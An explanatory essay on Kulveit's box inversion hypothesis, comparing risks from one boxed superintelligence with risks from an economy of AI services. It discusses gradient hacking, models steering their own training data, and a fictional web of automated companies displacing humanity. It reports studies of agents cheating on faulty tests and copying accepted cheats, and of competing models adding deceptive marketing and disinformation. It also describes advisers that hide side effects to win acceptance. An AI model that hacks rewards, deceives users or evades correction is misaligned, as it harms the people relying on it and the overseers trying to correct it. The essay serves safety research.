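# Jan Kulveit's Box Inversion Hypothesis

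## What the hypothesis claims and the two views of AI risk it connects

Jan Kulveit proposed the box inversion hypothesis in October 2020. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, picture the danger in two very different ways. His hypothesis is that the two pictures contain largely the same problems, with inside and outside swapped.

In the better-known picture, the fear is that a box holding a single superintelligence will fail. Superintelligence here means a system that outperforms people at practically every intellectual task, and the box means everything intended to contain it, such as a computer without network access or operators with an off switch.

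The other view involves many AI services and automated companies rather than a single dominant machine. They multiply, buy from each other and improve until no person can follow what the economy around humanity is doing. Here humanity is in the box instead of the AI, behind whatever laws and defences still protect it, and the fear is that outside pressure will crush the box. *Box inversion hypothesis* (2020), the post in which Kulveit introduced the idea, takes its name from this swap.

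### One agent or many services

Agent foundations is the research programme closest to the first picture. It studies advanced AI through the theory of idealised agents, including their goals and beliefs, how they change themselves, and how they respond to correction. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the programme's open problems, starts from the fact that a real agent is part of the world it acts on, and sorts the resulting difficulties into four areas. Decision theory concerns how such an agent should choose. Textbook theory assumes the agent has a function from actions to outcomes, which an embedded agent lacks. Embedded world-models is about how an agent can hold a useful model of a world much bigger than itself. Robust delegation concerns a version of the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts on your behalf to do what you want. Subsystem alignment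 is about keeping the parts of one agent from working against you or each other.

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is Eric Drexler's alternative. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), Drexler (2019) objected that researchers had modelled advanced AI as a rational agent, a concept taken from idealised models of human decision makers. He started from services, which are tasks that a system performs for someone, such as translating a text or recognising an image. General intelligence then belongs to the whole collection of services, provided that one of them is developing new services, because the collection can either do any task that comes up or build a system that does it.

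Drexler's case for expecting services instead of one agent starts with AI research. If progress in AI lets people automate every human task bit by bit, it also lets them automate AI research, which is made up of human tasks. Designing training algorithms, building benchmarks and laying out chips are different jobs, and none of them requires competence at everything. So AI can speed up the development of AI, perhaps explosively, without any single system rewriting itself. Drexler adds that a self-transforming agent would be harder to build than the services and would offer little that they don't, so the incentive to build one is weak.

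Engineering practice supports the same conclusion, because developers prefer to finish a stable product and test it before release, which is hard to do if the product keeps redesigning itself. Drexler's usual example is a superhuman translator. It might draw on deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but its job ends when the text is translated and doesn't reward long-term planning.

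In his report, Drexler warns that an economy of services still carries "ample risks", including addictive applications and stronger tools for bad actors, and he calls for more study of how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging among services. He also does not expect containment to work, writing in one section title that competitive AI capabilities "will not be boxed".

Some parts of CAIS have held up better than others. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after the report, objects that Drexler neglected foundation models, which are large models that a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. It interprets CAIS as describing a separate model, trained from scratch, for each task in the economy. The omission is a real flaw in CAIS's account of how services are made, but it weakens box inversion less, because the hypothesis needs many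 interacting systems and doesn't need each to have its own training run.

A harder problem for Kulveit is Drexler's own argument that "multi-agent systems are structurally inequivalent to single agents" and that problematic behaviour emerging among services differs from the classic risks of a single agent. Anyone who thinks the two sets of problems correspond has to explain how they can when the systems differ this much.

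### From a retreat to two posts

The idea came out of an attempt to settle the disagreement. In late 2018, a retreat brought together researchers from FHI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of agent foundations began, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning techniques. They held an extended "double crux", an exercise in which people who disagree look for the underlying claims that would change their minds. Drexler and Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, were central to it. Drexler had been circulating the parts of his report as online documents since December 2016 and released the last of them in November 2018.

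Kulveit then spent two years trying to make the resulting text understandable. He still judged it "quite inadequate" but published it on 20 October 2020, hoping that someone else would understand the ideas and describe them more clearly. *Box inversion hypothesis* is hard to read. It opens with an apology, assumes that the reader knows both research programmes and summarises neither.

Kulveit later co-founded the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group in Prague. In a podcast interview, *32 - Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Filan (2024) describes the group's subject as complex systems composed of both humans and AIs. The group's 2022 announcement called it "quite likely" that the safety issues of a boxed AI and those of an AI ecosystem are deeply connected. One commenter on the announcement disagreed, arguing that the boundary between developers and their one powerful AI is far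 more difficult and lethal than every other boundary, and different in kind. If the commenter is right, lessons from the AI economy will not help much with the boundary where help is needed most.

In *Box inversion revisited*, published in November 2023, Kulveit (2023) explained three of the original's four pairs of problems at greater length. He admitted that writing as dense as the original was "incomprehensible to almost anyone".

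### Two propositions and four pairs

The 2020 version of the hypothesis consists of two propositions:

1. Something close to a duality, or an isomorphism, exists between the technical safety problems of agent foundations and some of the technical problems that CAIS implies.
2. The match holds between enough properties that some solutions to problems on one side translate into solutions on the other.

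An isomorphism is a one-to-one match between two structures that preserves the relations among their parts. A duality is, loosely, a match that also swaps roles, so that the inside of one structure corresponds to the outside of the other. The second proposition matters more in practice, because a researcher could accept the first alone without changing their work.

*Box inversion hypothesis* gives four examples of matched problems, in a few words each. With the terms spelled out, they are:

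| One powerful AI | An economy of AI services |
|---|---|
| Demons: unintended optimisers with their own goals that arise inside a search or training process | Molochs: patterns of competition that behave as if they had a goal which none of the competitors chose |
| Ontologies: the sets of concepts into which systems divide the world | Service catalogues: mappings from what someone wants to the service that should be run |
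| Manipulation of the human operator | Addictive services |
| A "hard core" of safety: tiling (building successors that keep the original's goals), human-compatibility, and some notions of corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown) | Defensive stability, and a layer of security services that stops dangerous services and protects people |

Kulveit claims that these examples follow a pattern and that readers can find more. As an exercise, he recommends taking a favourite problem from one side and translating it to the other. He warns that replacing the word "agent" with "service" is not enough.

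Kulveit reworded the hypothesis in 2023 and now makes three claims: that the two pictures show largely the same situation, that a transformation which turns the box inside out relates them, and that the metaphor is "surprisingly deep" and can point to the hard parts of some problems. The ecosystem view is also broader, with CAIS now one example alongside Scott Alexander's writing on an "ascended economy" that runs without regard to people. Kulveit also extends the match between the two views, so that most problems in one are now supposed to have a counterpart in the other.

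But the rewrite omits the second proposition of 2020, and none of its three claims implies that a solution on one side yields a solution on the other. Pointing to the hard part of a problem is useful, but much less so than solving it. Kulveit doesn't present the omission as a retreat, and it may only reflect a looser style of writing. The rewrite also leaves out the pair about manipulation and addictive services.

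### Circle inversion

The geometry behind the name is a transformation of the plane. Clark University's *Compass Geometry* defines it as follows. Fix a circle with centre O and radius r. Each point P other than O goes to the point P′ on the ray from O through P for which

OP × OP′ = r².

Inversion swaps the points inside the circle with those outside and leaves points on the circle where they are. A second inversion in the same circle undoes the first.

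Inversion does not preserve distances. With r = 1, two points on a ray at distances 0.1 and 0.2 from the centre go to 10 and 5, so the gap between them grows fifty-fold, from 0.1 to 5. Two points on the same ray at 0.9 and 0.95 go to about 1.11 and 1.05, so their gap grows only from 0.05 to about 0.06. In general, the distance between the images of two points P and Q is r² × PQ / (OP × OQ), where O is the centre, so the closer the points are to the centre, the more inversion stretches the distance between them.

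Whether two circles intersect does survive. Draw one circle whose diameter runs along the ray from 0.2 to 0.5, and another whose diameter runs from 0.4 to 0.8. They cross. The images are circles too, with diameters from 2 to 5 and from 1.25 to 2.5, and they also cross. The reason is short: a point that lies on both circles goes to a point that lies on both images. (A crossing at O itself is the exception. Two circles that touch only at O turn into parallel lines.)

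Inversion can turn a box inside out. For example, a circle of radius 0.5 centered on O maps to a circle of radius 2, and everything inside the original circle ends up outside the new one.

Inversion makes some hard geometry problems easy. One such problem is to find a circle that passes through O, the center of inversion, and touches two given circles that don't pass through O. Inversion turns the unknown circle into a straight line that touches two circles, and drawing such a line is a school exercise. Inverting the line then gives the original circle. In 2020, Kulveit hoped that some safety problems would similarly be easier in one view than in the other, as happens with other useful dualities.

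### How literal is the mapping?

A commenter on the 2020 post asked whether Kulveit meant a true mathematical mapping or a conceptual one, with the mathematics only as an analogy. The commenter thought that if the mapping was mathematical, the name should perhaps refer to a sphere or hypersphere instead of a box. If it was conceptual, the commenter wanted to know which features of the geometry should carry over, and whether two in particular mean anything for AI safety: the centre of the circle has no image, and distances inside the circle stretch unevenly when they map to the outside.

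Nobody replied under the post. Geometers add a single point at infinity to the plane and pair it with the centre, as Clark University does, but Kulveit doesn't identify in either of his posts anything in an AI system or an economy that could correspond to the centre or the radius. These choices matter in geometry because changing the centre changes the image of every point.

Kulveit's own statements are closer to the analogy. *Box inversion hypothesis* describes "something like a partial isomorphism, which does not hold between all properties", and suggests that someone who knows category theory, the mathematics of structure-preserving maps, could express it better. Three years later Kulveit still had no "satisfying formalisation". He offered an intuition about the boundaries around a boxed AI, an ecosystem of AIs and humanity, which was that the exact structure inside a boundary is perhaps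 not all that important.

A partial match partly answers Drexler, because a single agent and a system of services can differ in structure while some of their problems share properties. But it lacks the guarantee that made inversion useful to geometers. The geometric formula gives an image for every point except the centre, and anyone can check the result, whereas a reader using box inversion has to propose a counterpart and judge informally whether it fits. A solution to one problem will also carry over to its counterpart only if it relies on the properties they share, and Kulveit gives no general way to tell which those are.

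Other people do seem to see the pattern. A second commenter on the 2020 post had had the same intuition for at least five years and thanked Kulveit for putting it into words. The chief technology officer of a growing company suggested that roles might connect the two views, since in one an agent delegates to a sub-agent and expects it to conform to a role, while in the other the participants find themselves in roles within a system and push against them. Kulveit also reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, could roughly understand the pattern from his description and produce new pairs, though he had picked the printed example from about ten. This is decent evidence that the analogy is easy to extend, but weak evidence for the second proposition, because two problems can sound alike and still need quite different solutions.

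The hypothesis therefore has to be tested by asking what the two problems in each pair share, where they differ, and whether a solution to one helps with the other.

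## Hidden goals inside one AI and runaway competition among many

The first of the four pairs matches demons, the unintended optimisers inside a search, with molochs. Arbital's *Optimization daemons* illustrates a demon with natural selection, which pushed DNA towards making more copies of itself and eventually produced brains that can plan. Selection favoured brains because their goals at first lined up well with reproduction, but people now use contraception to avoid having children.

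A moloch is a situation in which many actors each compete sensibly but together produce an outcome none of them wanted. The name comes from Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*.

Kulveit sees the same mechanism behind hidden goals inside one AI and runaway competition among many. It starts with an imperfect search and some way to exploit the imperfection. A feedback loop then reinforces the exploit until a new optimiser appears with its own goal.

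### Inside a training process

Training a neural network is a search over its parameters, the numbers that determine what it does. The usual method, gradient descent, repeats one small step:

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for the parameters and L for the loss, which measures how badly the network does on its training examples. ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η sets the step size. The search is imperfect because each step uses only the slope at the current point, so it can miss a much better network that lies beyond a region of higher loss.

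*Demons in Imperfect Search* describes search as a ball rolling downhill through a very high-dimensional space. The ball leaves some features of the landscape behind, but those that keep it nearby continue to shape its path. It first runs into bumps, then barriers, then winding paths with high walls. It slows to a crawl even though there is plenty of lower ground left to reach.

The tale explains how a search can get trapped, but the walls in it don't plan. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) reserves the word "optimiser" for a system that internally searches through options, such as plans or strategies, for ones that do well by some objective. A trained network could meet that test. In the feared case, a network that has picked up its own goal behaves during training so that the updates that should have removed the goal leave it in place. Researchers call this gradient hacking.

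Kulveit doubts that gradient hacking is very likely in systems like large language models. He worries more about AI systems manipulating their training data, which he considers technically easier, and likely once AI actions feed back closely into that data. To hack its gradients, a network has to control how an update will change its own weights, whereas it can influence the data just by writing text that ends up in a training set. Suppose a chatbot slightly favours one political party. Users post its answers online, a developer collects the posts, and the next model favours the party a little more. This can happen without the chatbot having a plan, though a chatbot with a plan could use the same route.

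In the 2024 interview with Filan, Kulveit said that this loop was not really closed, or at least not fast. A model's outputs already changed the world, but those changes affected the model only through later training. His worry applies more as that delay shrinks. Because the loop also runs through users, websites and other developers, even Kulveit's preferred version of the demon problem is partly about an ecosystem.

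### From grant applications to a web of companies

Kulveit's example of a moloch is a race among scientists for grants. Funders look for promising research by reading applications, but a scientist can improve an application without improving the research. Suppose ten scientists share a fixed pot of grant money in proportion to the hours they spend applying. At ten hours each, everyone gets 10%. If one of them doubles to twenty hours, that scientist gets 20/110, or about 18%. Once the others also spend twenty hours, everyone is back at 10%, with ten fewer hours each for science. Anyone who refuses to take part soon loses their place to someone who will, and if they all agree to cap their hours, each can gain by cheating.

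Kulveit says that this loosely matches the demon mechanism. The search, the exploit and the feedback loop are all there, but the last part fits less well, because the race only pushes towards more hours of applying and the scientists do the planning. By the test in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, each scientist is an optimiser, but the race probably isn't. In 2020, *Box inversion hypothesis* described a moloch more strictly, as a set of services with "emergent agent-like properties" and misaligned objectives.

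*Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas* argues that "moloch" should mean something narrower than "any situation in which people would gain by coordinating". In a true moloch, one competitor gets ahead by sacrificing something they all value, and the rest must sacrifice it too or lose. Grants fit this meaning because the scientists give up research time. So does the competition for audiences between language models studied in *Moloch's Bargain*. In its simulations, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were explicitly told to stay truthful.

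For the largest version, Kulveit starts from an idealised market. In it, companies may sell mostly to each other, but every supply chain ends with a person who wants something, so human demand determines what the economy makes. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of ways AI could harm whole societies, includes a fictional story about a "production web" in which that link breaks. Kulveit calls this the "web of companies".

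The scenario begins with competing technology companies selling "management assistant" software that recommends profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their job. One company adds an engineering version that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, machines can do almost any job faster and more cheaply than people. Productivity jumps, prices fall, and most workers who lose their jobs get generous severance. Companies that keep human staff can't match the prices and go out of business.

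Automated companies also close deals faster with each other than with anyone who has to wait for a human. A group of them in materials, construction, utilities, freight and precision manufacturing comes to supply everything its members need. Their objectives are a vague mixture of profit, size, market share and status, which the software learned by imitating human executives. Auditors find no records that a person can read, and even the boards can't tell whether their companies are serving people or appeasing them. By the time the answer is clear, people depend on the group for basic needs and can't stop it from using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

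Kulveit's mechanism fits this story better than it fits the grant race. The market is a search for what people want, but its weakness is that a sale to another machine-run company counts as much as a sale to a person. Fast companies then prefer fast partners, which creates a feedback loop. The result also looks more like an optimiser, because the companies in it plan, trade and defend their facilities. Critch and Russell use the story to illustrate a type of risk, not to estimate how likely it is. Their real example is far milder. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies wiped over a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes, and people were able to reverse the damage.

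The two sides differ in who can fix the problem. A training run has an owner who can change the loss, inspect the network or go back to an earlier copy, but nobody has that kind of control over a market. Critch and Russell therefore call for new norms of behaviour among the agents and for regulators who coordinate in advance, with American food and drug regulation as a precedent. Even a perfect method for finding demons in a network would not settle who should apply the equivalent to an economy, or with what authority.

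### Sub-agents, super-agents and the boundary between them

Box inversion turns a problem with a sub-agent into a problem with a super-agent. The sub-agent is a demon, a part with the wrong goal inside a system that people meant to build. Inverting the box gives a moloch, a system that has the wrong goal as a whole even though each of its parts may be doing exactly what its owner wants. *Box inversion hypothesis* claims that, for some abstract properties, the only difference between the two problems is where we draw the boundary of the "system".

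A comment on the 2022 announcement by the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group illustrates this claim with a small three-layer network trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network according to the rewards it earns. We would normally call the network one agent, but we could equally call it three agents that pass messages to each other, and the training would be identical. The commenter then imagines rewarding the network for manipulating people, solving mathematics problems and helping people. If each layer handled just one of these tasks, and training adjusted only the layer responsible, the layers would acquire different values and the network's behaviour would be a compromise among them. The commenter acknowledges that real networks specialise far less neatly.

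So the number of agents can depend on how a system is described, which supports Kulveit's view. But in this example, one developer runs a single training process that adjusts all three layers, and economies have nothing equivalent. Two rival companies have separate owners and separate profits, and these stay separate even if we describe the companies as one agent.

The boundaries in Kulveit's own intuition are Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates the inside of something from its outside. Once you know the state of the blanket, B, the internal variables I give you no further information about the external variables E:

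p(I, E | B) = p(I | B) × p(E | B)

For a boxed AI, the blanket is roughly its inputs and outputs. The equation supports part of Kulveit's guess that the structure inside might not matter much. What happens inside affects people only through the boundary, so two systems that behave identically there are equally dangerous. They may not be equally easy to fix, though, because fixing a system usually means changing what is inside it.

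He adds that our sense of what counts as an individual comes from experience with humans and is a poor guide to AI systems, as it is to bacteria and plants. Drexler agrees, and lists the expectation that advanced AI will "exist as individuals" among the field's tacitly biological assumptions. Kulveit concludes that one AI and many are less different than they look, whereas Drexler concludes that models of a single agent cover only a small part of what people could build.

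### When is a group an agent?

Kulveit would like a theory to settle this. He calls the subject hierarchical agency, meaning agents made of other agents, as a company is made of departments and a department is made of people. Under his working test, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, something is an agent if a description of it in terms of goals and beliefs is short and predicts its behavior well. For example, "the cat is chasing the mouse" is much shorter than a physical description of the cat and still predicts what the cat will do.

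Game theory describes agents on the same level, such as two countries or two companies. In *Hierarchical Agency*, a post in the form of a conversation with the language model Claude, Kulveit (2024) calls for an equally good theory of the relations between wholes and their parts. He wants it to treat both as the same type of object, represent their goals, and be able to describe conflicts between levels. His test case is a cult whose members approve of what they do. Comparing their preferences with the cult's reveals no conflict, yet they seem to have lost some of their agency to the group.

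Existing mathematical theories fall short. Social choice theory, which studies voting and similar procedures, combines individual preferences into a collective result, but that result is something like a contract, not another agent. Market models include influence in both directions, but Kulveit told Filan that they allow too narrow a range of interactions. His best hope is active inference, a theory from neuroscience that describes both perception and action as ways to reduce prediction errors. In 2024 he still had no satisfactory answer to what distinguishes a real super-agent from a mere group of agents.

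The answer isn't obvious. A reader replied with a toy model in which two agents don't combine into a larger one. Two players each choose heads, tails or a fair coin flip, and a choice counts as intentional if some beliefs and preferences would make it the single best option. Suppose both choose to flip. Each choice can be intentional on its own, for example if each player wants to match the other but expects any fixed choice to meet its opposite. But the pair has no collective intention. Flipping both coins gives each of the four outcomes a probability of 1/4, so the expected value is the average of the four, and some fixed pair of choices always does at least as well.

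Drexler makes a similar argument. There is no standard way to add up the preferences of many agents, and game theory shows that rational agents can reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than an available alternative. Services can also compete or criticise each other's proposals, which is often what a customer wants, and the customer can choose which service to talk to. Treating the services as a single entity leaves out that choice, which is why he calls single-agent and multi-agent models structurally inequivalent.

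Kulveit can accept most of this. In the grant race, rational agents reach an outcome that is bad for everyone. For Drexler, that would count against calling the scientists a single agent, but it is also what makes the race a moloch in Kulveit's sense. The two readings are compatible because a group can fail to pursue its members' interests and still push steadily in one direction.

Drexler doesn't rule out the stronger kind of moloch. Later in the same report he writes that "there is no bright line between agents and non-agents" and that coupled services could develop risky agent-like behaviour by accident. Part of the research he calls for would use the theory of agents to work out what could go wrong. Agent foundations would then be useful for understanding the service economy, which is close to what Kulveit hoped for. But Drexler expects bad interactions among services to be routine and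 familiar to researchers, which is much less alarming than a hidden optimiser that surprises its developer.

Institutions also change more slowly than neural networks. Governments and firms improve themselves slowly and unreliably, and a new one takes years to grow, which gives everyone else time to respond. A training run can change a network completely in weeks. Anyone who uses today's institutions as evidence about superintelligence, or the reverse, has to allow for this gap. The gap narrows if firms run on software, as in the production web story, where other software upgrades the firms' management software.

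The technology executive who proposed roles as the link between the two sides, in a comment on the 2020 post, observed that companies have found fairly reliable ways to get employees to act in the company's interest, without any mathematical theory of how. Companies do this largely through roles and processes, which depend on everyone knowing that everyone else knows them. Rules that suit a small team stop working as it grows. An engineer at a very large company replied that part of this work is aligning people on shared goals, and part is finding mutually beneficial trades, which mostly stay informal. The executive wasn't sure that the idea made sense, but roles and processes could at least be tried on a group of AI agents.

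### Cheating and stalling in teams of AI agents

Two studies from late 2026 examined groups of AI agents under controlled conditions. Both are relevant to box inversion, though neither was designed to test it.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by deliberately writing code that produced the wrong answer.

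Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of past submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistently cheating agent in each network. No submissions were labelled as accepted. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but stood at 12% when they posted warnings.

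This case has most of Kulveit's mechanism: a faulty check, a way to exploit it, and a loop through the shared record. The loop formed although every model's weights stayed fixed, so examining one agent alone would have missed it. That supports his claim that the ecosystem has dangers of the same general shape as those inside a single AI. But no new optimiser appeared. Agents copied a trick, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule when the networks moved on to a second problem. Models also differed in how they responded, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

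Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. A developer could do the same when training a single model, since a faulty check is the weak point in both cases. This is a small example of a solution that carries over, though one could find it without a theory of inversion. Researchers don't yet know whether cheats that are accepted and enter a training set cause lasting misalignment. This is the open problem closest to Kulveit's worry about data.

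*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) makes a more direct comparison between one agent and many. In its scenarios, several users have competing claims on a shared resource, and either a single agent coordinates for all of them or each user has their own agent in a team. The study covers five models and 77 scenarios in four settings: a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings.

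Teams that could exchange messages did worse in every setting. In the computing budget setting, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%. In larger teams, a smaller share of agents did anything. Among Claude Sonnet 5 agents, that share fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group orders, one user's special request was nearly always sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the request in view only 47–67% of the time when ordering.

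These teams don't look much like molochs, because many agents stalled or acted before reading their messages, whereas everyone in the grant race works harder. The results also count against the guess that structure inside the boundary hardly matters. The users, the resource and the underlying model were the same in both arrangements, but the outcome differed by a factor of two. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog studied agents that shared a goal. They found that teams in a simulated consultancy and a simulated software firm reached more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent did.

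Paliskara and colleagues could often close the gap, and one of their fixes resembles the executive's idea of roles. They added a team lead, with no jobs of its own, to the teams sharing a computing budget. When the lead was instructed to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users beat the coordinator. For group bookings, letting only a lead check out did no better than running the episode again, but blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages helped. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised Opus 5's success from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The researchers controlled the whole environment in all these cases, and they warn that nobody can count on a lead or extra guidance in workspaces where separate users' agents happen to meet.

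## Mismatched concepts and manipulated users

The pair of ontologies and service catalogues is about systems that people can't describe properly, because the systems divide up the world differently from the people who oversee them. A moloch, by contrast, can arise even among systems that people understand perfectly well.

### When concepts don't match

Kulveit lists three ways in which an AI's ontology can cause problems for its overseers. One is that the AI may use concepts so unlike ours that nobody can find the part of its world model they want to steer. For example, someone who wants an AI to avoid polluting rivers needs it to have something like the concept of pollution.

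Human concepts can also break down in new situations. For example, an AI instructed to protect people has no obvious way to decide whether a computer emulation of a person's brain counts as a person.

Finally, an AI may start with human-like concepts and outgrow them. Suppose its designers define diamonds as crystals of carbon atoms, and the AI later replaces its model of chemistry with one based on quantum fields. Nothing in the new model corresponds exactly to "carbon atom", so any goal or safety monitor that relied on the old concept may stop working.

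The counterpart in CAIS is the service catalogue, which matches requests to services. Safety in CAIS depends partly on this matching. In Kulveit's example, anyone who tries to create "a service to destroy the world" gets arrested.

He describes two ways the catalogue could fail. More and more services may sell only to other services, turning non-human inputs into non-human outputs, until a regulator can no longer tell what most of the economy is doing. Attackers may exploit gaps between the catalogue's categories and reality, for instance by ordering something forbidden as a dozen parts that each look harmless.

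The two problems match well here. Services that people can't understand resemble an AI with alien concepts, and gaps in the catalogue resemble cases where human concepts no longer apply. The main difference is that companies and criminals gain from finding the category in the catalogue with the weakest rules, whereas an AI can misapply a concept without anyone wanting it to.

### Matching tasks to services by position

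Drexler describes how a catalogue could work without a list of named categories. Neural networks already represent images, sentences and products as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and give similar things similar vectors. He suggests training networks to place tasks and services in one shared space, so that each task lands near the services that perform it well. A request becomes a vector q, each service has a vector k, and the system looks for the services with the highest cosine similarity:

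sim(q, k) = q · k / (|q| |k|)

A toy space might have two dimensions, one for how much a job involves images and one for how much it involves language. Captioning a photograph might sit at (0.6, 0.8). An image classifier at (1, 0) scores 0.6 and a translator at (0, 1) scores 0.8. A service at (0.8, 0.6) that describes pictures scores 0.96, so it gets the job. Real spaces have tens to thousands of dimensions, where two random vectors nearly always score close to 0, so a high score is unlikely to be chance. The search is also fast. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds 100 near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds, and Alibaba uses it to recommend products.

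In his picture, services are tiles that cover the space. A broad service is a large tile, and a gap between tiles is a service that nobody has built yet. A request that falls into a gap goes to a slower system that builds new services on demand.

A regulator would find this harder to work with than a list. In a well-trained space, distance predicts how well a service will do a task, not how dangerous it is. A service that helps chemists avoid toxic molecules would sit very close to one that searches for them, since both need nearly the same skill. Regulators also can't review a service in advance if it doesn't exist until a customer asks for it. These problems make Kulveit's worry about catalogues more concrete, but they don't count against Drexler's argument, because he offers the scheme as a route to general capability, not as a safety measure.

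They also bring the two halves of the pair very close together, because the shared space is an ontology learned by a neural network. If researchers found a reliable way to translate a network's concepts into human ones, they could apply it directly to such a catalogue. This is a better example of a solution carrying over than any in the demon and moloch pair. But it depends on requests in the economy actually going through a learned space. If companies find suppliers through contacts and price lists, there is much less for the method to interpret.

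### Did the EU repair its categories?

Kulveit's practical example is the European Union's AI Act. He wrote in November 2023 that the EU had spent a few years building the law around an ontology of dangerous applications, and that ChatGPT then showed the ontology did not fit. A language model has no single application. Its training objective, predicting the next piece of text, sounds harmless, but the model's abilities grow with the size of the training run and can extend to synthetic biology or human persuasion.

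He was right about the history. The legal commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* confirms that general-purpose models were not part of the initial draft.

The final AI Act, adopted seven months after Kulveit's post, has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, such a model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.

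Computation is still only a proxy for danger. A recital in the European Union's *AI Act Documents* says thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risk, but a fixed threshold becomes a worse predictor as algorithms improve. Suppose the computation needed for some dangerous ability halves every year. If it takes 4 × 10²⁵ operations today, it will take 5 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is half the Act's threshold of 10²⁵. The Act therefore requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary. The threshold can also catch models that lack dangerous abilities. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a company above the threshold can contest the presumption by showing what its model can and can't do. The legal test is therefore capability, and the amount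 of computation mostly determines who has to prove it.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which amended the Act in July 2026, did not change these classification rules. Its largest change postponed the rules for high-risk applications to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. In the recitals, the European Union blames the delay on late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

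The rules for general-purpose models are already in force. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office has had the power to enforce them since 2 August and sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) says the Commission can also restrict access to a model and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The EU is therefore enforcing rules for the categories it added late, while much of the older, application-based scheme is not yet in force.

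Two smaller changes in the Omnibus also move away from sorting AI by its stated use. The AI Office now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so one regulator oversees both the model and the product. A new ban covers AI intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent. It also covers systems that lack adequate safeguards and can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images, even if the developer describes them as general photo editors.

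The mismatch is partly repaired, but the repair suits one powerful model better than an economy of many. Article 51 classifies models one at a time and sets no threshold for the combined effects of many smaller models. The Act may at least reach some AI that consumers never see. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies that the Act may cover a model they never release to the public.

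Better thresholds would not help with Kulveit's other example, a service that designs ferrofluidic vacuum rotary feedthroughs. These parts use a magnetic liquid to keep air from leaking into a vacuum chamber around a spinning shaft. Should someone who wants to stop a rogue state from developing human-level AI keep track of these parts?

It's hard to say. Training AI takes advanced chips, and making chips takes vacuum equipment, so the part could matter. But many laboratories and factories use vacuum chambers for other things, and a regulator who tracked every such part would soon be tracking most of industry. Even an accurate catalogue entry doesn't settle the question, which depends on who is buying, what else they have bought and whether they could get the part elsewhere.

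A developer has a similar problem when deciding which of a network's millions of internal features to monitor. But the developer can record all of them and run the model again to see what changes, while the regulator depends on what companies report and can't rerun the economy.

### Pleasing the operator and pleasing the customer

Kulveit never explained his pairing of operator manipulation with addictive services. The following reconstruction is based on two passages in Drexler's report, and Kulveit may have had something else in mind.

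Drexler warns that even an AI that gives advice rather than acting can manipulate its client. If developers optimise the advice for its results, they also optimise it for acceptance, because advice that nobody follows has no results. The adviser will then tend to distort costs and risks until the client agrees. Drexler proposes optimising instead for the results the advice would have if the client followed it.

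Suppose a treatment is worth 10 to a patient who takes it and 0 to one who doesn't. If the adviser describes the side effects honestly, 40% of patients accept, and if it hides them, 90% do. An adviser scored on overall results gets p × V, where p is the probability of acceptance and V is the value of the treatment to those who accept. That score is 4 if the adviser is honest and 9 if it hides the side effects. An adviser scored only on V gets 10 either way.

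The conditional score removes the reward for manipulation but doesn't reward honesty. It also works only if V doesn't depend on who accepts. If the treatment helps young patients more than old ones, the adviser can raise its average by frightening the old ones away. To prevent this, a developer would have to estimate the value for each patient separately.

Competition can undo the remedy. Drexler warns that if demand is the measure of a developer's success, the most appealing advice will win, and it will often be harmful, just as the news that attracts the most attention is often false. Elsewhere in the report, he describes services that are "detrimental, yet welcomed by their targets", and says that companies were already using AI to make games more addictive and filter bubbles more comfortable.

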